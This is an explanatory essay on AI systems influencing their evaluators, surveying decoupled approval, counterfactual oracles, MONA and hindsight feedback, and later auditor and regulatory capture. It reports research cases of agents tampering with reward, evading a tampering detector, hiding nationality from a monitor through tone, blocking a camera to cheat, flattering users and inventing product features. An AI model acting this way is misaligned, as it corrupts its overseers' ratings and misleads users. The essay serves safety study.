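| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, which the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

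Policy gradients use the rule above, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. Decoupled Q-learning also needs a correction for how often the agent requests feedback on each action. Without this correction, the agent tampered in 19 per cent of episodes.

The standard agent spent its time on the blocks and collected hardly any apples. The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's reward and ended the episode when it classified the agent's behaviour as tampering. It caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The difference between 78 and 84 per cent means little, because the standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points from run to run.

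Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could use a detector to decide whether to release a system. This would avoid directly training the system to evade the detector, but developers who kept retraining until a version passed would still select for evasion.

Much of the improvement came from optimizing approval one action at a time. This training gave agents no incentive to seek out the blocks, and they tampered only when they came across some on the way to an apple. With policy gradients, decoupling further reduced tampering from 18 to 6 per cent of episodes. The agent trained on true rewards tampered equally often, although it gained nothing by doing so, so the remaining cases were probably accidents.

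The approval in this experiment came from a neural network rather than people. The network had already been trained on the true rewards, so its approval was nearly always right. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate.

### Good moods and acquired tastes

Changes in people are harder to cancel than points from a button. Suppose a chatbot gives either honest advice, worth 1 point by a user's original standards, or flattery, worth 0. Receiving flattery raises her ratings by 2 points, but in one case it raises all of them and in the other it raises only her ratings of flattery. Let p be the share of the chatbot's replies that are flattering. With decoupled approval, the average ratings are:

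| Effect of receiving flattery | Rating of honest advice | Rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Raises every rating by 2 | 1 + 2p | 2p |
| Raises only ratings of flattery by 2 | 1 | 2p |

Without decoupling, flattery would score 2 points and honest advice 1 in both the second and third rows. Decoupling fixes the second row, where honest advice stays one point ahead no matter how often the chatbot flatters. It would therefore cancel the effect of a general good mood, such as the one the simulated transplant patient was in after he skipped his medication.

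In the third row, honest advice is rated higher than flattery only if p is below one half. A chatbot that flatters 30 per cent of the time gets an average of 0.6 for flattery, so training makes it flatter less, and the rating of flattery falls further. One that flatters 60 per cent of the time gets 1.2, and training pushes it towards flattering everyone. A stronger effect on taste lowers the threshold. If flattery raised its own ratings by 10 points, honest advice would be rated higher only while the chatbot flattered less than a tenth of the time.

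Lasting changes make this worse, because p then has to include everyone who has ever acquired the taste. Suppose a single flattering reply changes a user permanently, and the chatbot flatters in only a tenth of its replies. After seven replies, about 52 per cent of users will have acquired the taste, and users' ratings will slightly favour flattery overall. A company that began collecting ratings at that point would train its chatbot to flatter more.

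An acquired taste breaks the proof's assumption that corruption affects all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing". They think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method can still work if the system rarely chooses such actions, which fits the example. The apple experiment gives this suspicion some support, since they say the assumption didn't strictly hold there either.

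Decoupled approval is also harder to apply to chatbots, because a supervisor has to read a flattering or persuasive reply to judge it, whereas he can judge a proposal to throw a block without anyone throwing it. If reading the reply changes his rating, it doesn't help that the chatbot sent the user a different one. Asking a stranger to judge the reply would help with flattery, but not with convincing falsehoods.

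Decoupled approval also needs accurate ratings. If evaluators can't see what is wrong with a faulty program, the system will still learn to write more programs like it. Decoupling may also make evaluation harder, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, because a supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action that the system never took.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

If reading an answer can change the reader, a developer could score only the answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is clever enough to find an answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement.

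Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automated system can later measure, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, the automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer, for example by −(F − o)², so a bigger error means a lower score.
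5. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a score of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

Manipulating readers can't improve the oracle's score, because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. The average squared error is smallest when o is the expected value of F, so the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle has no advance information about whether an erasure will happen, so it gives the same answer when people do read it.

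Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody read its forecast. If people read it, the profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The oracle's errors therefore fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

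An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because it had changed the outcome. If several forecasts were self-fulfilling, the oracle would do best by choosing whichever was easiest to get exactly right, even if that forecast ruined the company.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the advantage by drawing two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which they don't. Only the world where the answer goes unread affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world where people read it.

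Counterfactual oracles are particularly useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. An oracle scored on published warnings would lose points if people heeded one and prevented the accident. A counterfactual oracle can predict what would happen if nobody heard the warning, which is what people need to know to prevent the accident. The paper also describes a version in which the erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world, so nobody has to discard real answers.

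### The cost for advice

Advice is much harder to score this way, because it has no effect until someone reads it. If a woman asks whether she should leave her job and nobody sees the reply, there is no result to compare with what would have happened without it. She can't rate the reply either, so the method rules out the feedback that chatbots usually learn from.

She could turn her question into a forecast by asking how satisfied she would be after a year in a new job. But when the oracle's answer was erased, someone would have to take such a job for the oracle to get a score. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased.

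Erasures also have to be frequent enough for the oracle to learn. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only 1 per cent of the questions. People also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, allows a looser standard of success. It can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, so it has little room to manipulate them. It could, for example, pick a research project from a list. People would fund that project and another chosen at random, judge the results themselves, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. However, people read this oracle's answers, so it could still be rewarded for a project that succeeded because the oracle had endorsed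 it.

A counterfactual oracle could still learn from human judgement if it were asked to predict what people would decide without seeing its answer. For example, it could predict which of two plans an expert panel will prefer, with its prediction hidden from the panel. Reward models already learn in roughly this way, since they predict the choices of raters who don't see the predictions. But the raters do see the language model's answers, so the most important influence on their judgement, that of the answers themselves, remains.

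### Ignoring gains that pass through the user

With path-specific objectives, a system can still interact with its users, but its score excludes whatever it gains by changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to parts of the world they call "delicate". A person's political beliefs might be delicate, because it is hard to say which beliefs a system should encourage, and deliberately changing them can easily do harm.

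To score an action, the designer first estimates how the delicate part would develop if the system took a harmless default action instead. The designer then calculates the reward for the real action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. The path-specific calculation assumes that he stays where he is whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it recalculates from the new situation.

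A recommender built this way would gain nothing from making a user interested in politics. If she became interested on her own, it could still adapt to her new interest, unlike a recommender tied to her original tastes.

The method could also handle the acquired taste for flattery. The designer would score each reply by how the user would have rated it if the chatbot had never flattered her, which gives flattery 0 points and honest advice 1. That rating is hard to estimate. Ratings from similar people who have never used the chatbot might be a reasonable substitute, although they wouldn't reflect her personal reasons for liking a reply.

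Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on the toy news site where Krueger and colleagues had found that an outer training loop increased changes in users' interests. They treated interests as delicate but let the recommender gain from users' loyalty. As defaults, they tried users' original interests, the interests users would have after seeing random articles, and a simple rule for gradual change. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

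The simulated users' interests still drifted, however, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's views might be stable in this sense, but not if the articles they find most interesting also happen to radicalize them.

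The experiment with hostile posts on X suggests that such side effects occur. The posts made people colder towards the other party without noticeably increasing engagement, so removing the reward for hostility would have made little difference.

The designer also needs to know a lot about users. With more than one step, even a perfect experiment can't generally measure the effects that the method has to separate, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. People's beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which ones count as delicate is a moral choice.

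### Training each step on its own approval

A system can also influence its evaluators through a series of steps that each look harmless, like the simulated news feed that first polarized its users and then satisfied them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which aims to prevent such strategies.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains each action only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can then learn to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer. For example, a news feed might lose clicks now but gain them later by showing left-wing users right-wing articles they dislike. Under MONA the later clicks wouldn't count, so the feed would learn to show those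 articles only if the overseer approved.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on hidden ones. This setting resembles the problem of influencing a corrector, because the model helped set the standard it later had to meet.

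In the second setting, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the best legitimate clue predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

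The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. If it blocked the camera, it could push in a second box and score twice. Using the original project's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

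That MONA agent was trained with perfect approval, based on a strategy already known to be good. When Heath replaced this with approval from a model trained on examples, his best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so it may not have learned the task. Until someone runs longer tests, the lack of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

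Approval must also not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging copy of the model read the rewritten application and make a decision, and they based approval on that decision. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. An overseer who approves whatever a prediction market expects to succeed could have the same problem, since traders might spot the hidden information and correctly predict a high score.

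MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy. A flattering reply can win approval immediately. They also prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later situations and rewards, but not the current reward. The system can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that its current action will turn out well.

The method may also make systems less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, once played a strong move that top players at first took for a blunder.

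### Use in real products

All of these experiments took place in simulations or purpose-built tests, and no company seems to have announced a product trained with any of the methods. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

Common practice includes parts of these designs. When developers use RLHF with each reply rated separately, an early reply gets no credit for making the user easier to please later. But this protection disappears when they train a model on the outcome of a long conversation or choose between product versions by how often users return.

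A company could use decoupling in its A/B tests by asking both groups of users to rate replies from both versions, without saying which is which. Suppose A's replies deserve 1 point and B's deserve 0, but using B raises people's ratings by 2 points. An ordinary test would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. If using B raised ratings of both versions' replies equally, both groups in the decoupled test would rate A one point higher than B.

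If using B had made people like its replies more, people who had used A would still rate A at 1 and B at 0, but people who had used B would rate A at 1 and B at 2. The overall averages would tie, so the test wouldn't pick the better version. But the disagreement between the groups would show the company that using B had changed how people judged it.

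## Feedback given after the consequences are known

Decoupled approval changes which action a person rates, but a developer can also delay the rating until the consequences are known. A user who gives five stars to a warm but wrong answer about her taxes is partly rating a forecast, because she doesn't yet know whether she owes money. Once the tax office has written to her, she can rate what happened, and a chatbot that had only raised her hopes would get a lower rating.

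Hindsight feedback is feedback people give after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an answer. It works well against false forecasts, but less well when the consequences have changed the person giving the rating.

### Ratings that contain a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the usefulness of advice as the sum of what follows from it:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

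Here r₀, r₁ and so on measure how good each later moment is by the user's own preferences, and γ, a number below 1, gives distant moments less weight. A user who rates a reply immediately can rate only the U she expects. Her expectations depend on what the chatbot has just told her, so the chatbot can raise her rating by making her too optimistic.

If the person giving feedback first sees N further steps, she has to forecast only the rest of the sum. Liang and colleagues prove that leaving out the rest changes the difference between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst possible values of a single step. With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 at the start, about 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years.

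The proof uses one fixed set of preferences, so it covers a user who learns more over time but not one whose preferences change.

### Training a shopping assistant

In the main experiment, a shopper asks a chatbot about three versions of a product, such as a television. The chatbot can see each version's features, but the shopper can't. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid. If two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores about 0.77.

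A large language model played the shopper and judged which of two chatbots had served her better. For ordinary RLHF, it judged them as soon as the conversations ended. For hindsight training, it judged them only after the shopper had made her choice and found out whether her purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained small chatbots on 10,000 of these judgements.

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to invent features. In one conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution, and the listing for a third, cheaper one didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot told the shopper that the third one had 8K too, and she bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions.

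Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, giving each a shopping task and a requirement for the product. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
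|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. People using the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen.

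This is good evidence that people can recognize false claims about a product in hindsight. But half the participants finished in under five minutes, and the researchers had told them what to want. Nobody lived with the television or had time to change their mind about what makes a good one.

### When the simulation is wrong

Real consequences can take years and may hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, provided the simulator never reads the conversation. If it did, a persuasive chatbot might influence it too. The loan model in the MONA experiments influenced an unchanging copy of itself in this way.

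A chatbot could still exploit mistakes that the simulator makes on its own. Suppose the simulator wrongly assumes that every expensive television has 8K resolution. The chatbot can't change this assumption through what it writes, but training will reward the chatbot for selling expensive televisions. Errors unrelated to what the shopper buys are less harmful, since they mostly add noise.

The researchers also used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

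| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Usefulness of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained. However, the researchers collected the judgements before training the chatbot on them, so the training could not change the simulator. A company that kept updating one model as both chatbot and simulator would take a greater risk, because training might also reward flattering predictions. Predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is also much easier than predicting how someone will feel a year after leaving a job.

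### The cost of waiting

Companies with real products can wait to see outcomes, but waiting slows learning. Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues at Amazon report in *Progressive Horizon Learning* that long-term business measures at a company like theirs can take several months to mature, and that customers' preferences may shift in the meantime.

Netflix members can take weeks to finish a show. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a recommender that waited this long for feedback would be out of date, especially about new releases. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what members have done so far and trains the recommender on the prediction. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which updates its predictions of a delayed reward as evidence arrives. These methods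 save time by reintroducing a forecast, made by the company instead of the user. If a show has a gripping first episode and a terrible ending, the forecast could be too high until enough people have finished it.

It is also hard to tell which recommendation caused an outcome. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) wanted Google's recommenders to bring users back, but found that return visits were only weakly connected to any single recommendation. Suppose 90 per cent of users normally return next month, and one bad recommendation lowers this by a hundredth of a percentage point. An experiment would need about 140 million users in each group to detect the effect reliably. If a new version of the recommender made a hundred such mistakes per user and lowered the return rate by one percentage point, 14,000 users per group would be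 enough.

Delayed outcomes are much more useful for choosing between product versions than for training individual replies. But if a comparison runs long enough to reveal consequences, each version also has time to change its users.

### Satisfaction surveys

A survey can ask directly whether a product has served someone well, but few people answer. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) notes that platforms' surveys typically reach a small share of users. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes very low engagement with weekly surveys for an experimental news service. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a rating of everything a customer has done on a site can't show which interaction she liked.

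Meta has tested a survey that avoids this last problem by asking about one video at a time. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a Meta platform, straight after a video, how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". Adding the answer to a model that predicted next-day returns raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. The researchers then trained another model to predict the answers and used its predictions to rank videos. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by about 0.03 per cent and reports of bad content fell by about 1.4 per cent.

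Users in this survey forecast their own behaviour, so their answers aren't hindsight feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term benefit to users.

Other users were asked whether a video had been worth their time, but their answers did not significantly improve predictions of who would return. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits would therefore drop this one, although it comes closer to measuring whether the user benefited.

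### Return visits and dependence

Return visits are easier to collect than survey answers, and Pan and colleagues call retention Netflix's "north star". Someone who cancels a subscription has usually had weeks or months to judge it, so a high cancellation rate is good evidence that something is wrong. A low rate is harder to interpret. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative.

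In their 2026 study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found extreme cases in which users consulted it before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first", or kept coming back after saying they intended to act independently. All of these users would count as retained customers. But a man who gets good advice about a dispute with his landlord may settle it and never need the chatbot again, and a measure of return visits would record him as a lost customer.

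To tell these cases apart, a company could also ask people whether they want to use the product less and whether they can still manage without it.

### Outcomes that people never discover

People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what went wrong. The examples below show how different harms might affect a later rating.

| Harm | What the person later finds out | Effect on the rating |
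|---|---|---|
| The chatbot claims to have booked a table | The restaurant has no booking | Falls |
| The chatbot invents a feature | The product lacks it | Falls |
| The chatbot hides a cheaper product | The product works | Stays high |
| The chatbot confirms a false belief | Nothing, unless something contradicts it | Stays high |
| The advice changes the person's standards | Everything that happened | Stays high or rises |

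The third case occurred in Liang and colleagues' experiment. A shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her only about the $950 model. She bought it, and it met her requirement. The simulation had shown shoppers only what they bought, so training did little to discourage the chatbot from hiding the alternative. Telling people about the options they missed would help here, but nobody can do this for most decisions.

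Sharma and colleagues' data fit the fourth case. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude, and a much lower share to those in which they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers often identified the second group by users' expressions of regret. Still, it suggests that users withdraw approval when they notice something has gone wrong.

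The timing of feedback also matters. The simulated transplant patient might have rated the chatbot very differently a month after skipping his medication, though he might not have survived that long.

### Consequences that change the judge

In the last row of the table, the person knows everything relevant and still approves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied one way this happens. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing or choosing the change. He doubts that satisfying such preferences is a good measure of how well society has treated people.

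Suppose a chatbot discourages a woman from applying for a job abroad. A year later the job is gone, and she says she never really wanted to leave. She approves of the advice more because it closed off the alternative, though she may also have learned something about herself. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation partly by asking whether the preference would reverse if the option became available again. A company could ask her whether she would apply if the job were advertised tomorrow, although a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than a real offer.

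Other consequences change people more deeply. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices, such as having a child, where a person can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and it may change what she cares about most. If she compares her options by her present preferences, she ignores that she may judge them quite differently afterward.

Suppose a chatbot advises a man who is considering joining a strict religious order. He would score life in the order and life outside it out of 10 as follows, depending on when he is asked and what he has done.

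| When he judges | Life in the order | Life outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 3 | 6 |
| After a year in the order | 9 | 2 |
| After a year outside | 2 | 7 |

He will approve of either choice afterwards, rating it 9 if he joins and 7 if he doesn't. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings would therefore learn to encourage him to join, although he now prefers life outside and would still prefer it a year later if he stayed there. This happens even with a perfectly accurate simulation, or with a large experiment that follows real people for a year. Waiting longer would not help, unless his new preferences wore off.

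His approval after a year in the order isn't necessarily mistaken. Many parents are glad to have had children they once didn't want, and few people would tell them to go by their earlier preferences. We can't tell from the ratings whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count, and the same problem arose with recommenders that change their users' tastes.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including who they would become. A developer could apply this by having the chatbot ask the man this question before giving any advice, and by not basing its reward on which life he chooses. The chatbot would then earn no reward for converting him, but the developer could no longer use his later satisfaction to judge its advice.

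## Auditors and regulators who depend on those they check

People whose lives have changed because of a chatbot's advice may struggle to judge that advice independently, so a developer or government might ask an auditor or regulator instead. Auditors and regulators don't have to enjoy the product or live with its results, but they may depend on the company they check for money, future jobs or information, which gives the company ways to influence them.

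### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea is now identified with him.

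Stigler's explanation was that a small group with a lot to gain will organize, while a large group whose members each lose a little will not. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

An industry can influence the people who check it in at least four ways. It can pay them, as companies do when they hire their own auditors. It can offer them jobs later. ProMarket (2021), in an account of Stigler's theory, lists employment after politics alongside lobbying and campaign money. A company can control what its checkers know, since they often rely on it for documents and explanations. People who work closely with an industry for years may also come to share the views of the people in it, even without any reward.

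In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the commission that regulated the railways. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). The letter shows only that one lawyer expected the railways to capture the commission, though later writers have often cited it as proof that they did.

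Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture much more often than they demonstrate it. If a regulator makes several decisions that please an industry and then takes a job there, capture is plausible, but the regulator might have made the same decisions anyway. It also isn't enough to show that an industry gained from a rule, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Stigler had recommended working out the purpose of a law from its effects, which Carpenter and Moss consider far too casual. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

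1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that a company influences its auditor is usually a reason to improve the audit rather than abandon it.

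### Polluters who chose their own auditors

It is hard to prove that a company has influenced its auditor, because researchers seldom know what an independent auditor would have reported. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found this out by repeating auditors' measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also tested a different way of hiring and paying the auditors.

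Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

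Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. The industry then went to court unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

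The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
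- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. At those plants, the auditors had reported that 93 per cent of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit. When the colleges repeated the readings, 59 per cent were over it.

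In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

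Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Much of the bias in Gujarat went away when the incentives changed, although Duflo and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

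About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, mostly because of cleaner water. A few very high readings at old-system plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

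The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

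The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the repeat visits. Without the repeat visits, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

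Repeating a fifth of the readings can expose a good deal of cheating. If an auditor fakes the results of ten visits, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, the colleges have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one of them. A single mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating, because pollution varies from week to week, so the bonus depended on an average over several pollutants.

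Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies estimate the risk that a borrower won't repay a bond. The companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a common criticism that, under this model, neither concern for their reputation nor fear of penalties keeps the agencies honest.

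Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, isolated the effect of who pays by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched to charging issuers, and afterward they rose until the difference disappeared.

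S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Moody's ratings of the same bonds did not rise, so the increase was not due to bonds in general becoming safer. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

But higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that issuers share confidential information with agencies they hire.

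Both findings could be right, since payment may give an agency better information as well as a reason to be generous. A reform that stopped companies from paying their checkers could make the checkers more independent but less well informed, unless it also guaranteed them access. In Gujarat, the law already required plants to submit an audit, so the researchers could change who paid without letting the plants deny the auditors access.

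Credit rating agencies can also be biased when investors pay them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that these agencies lean towards the ratings those investors would prefer. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

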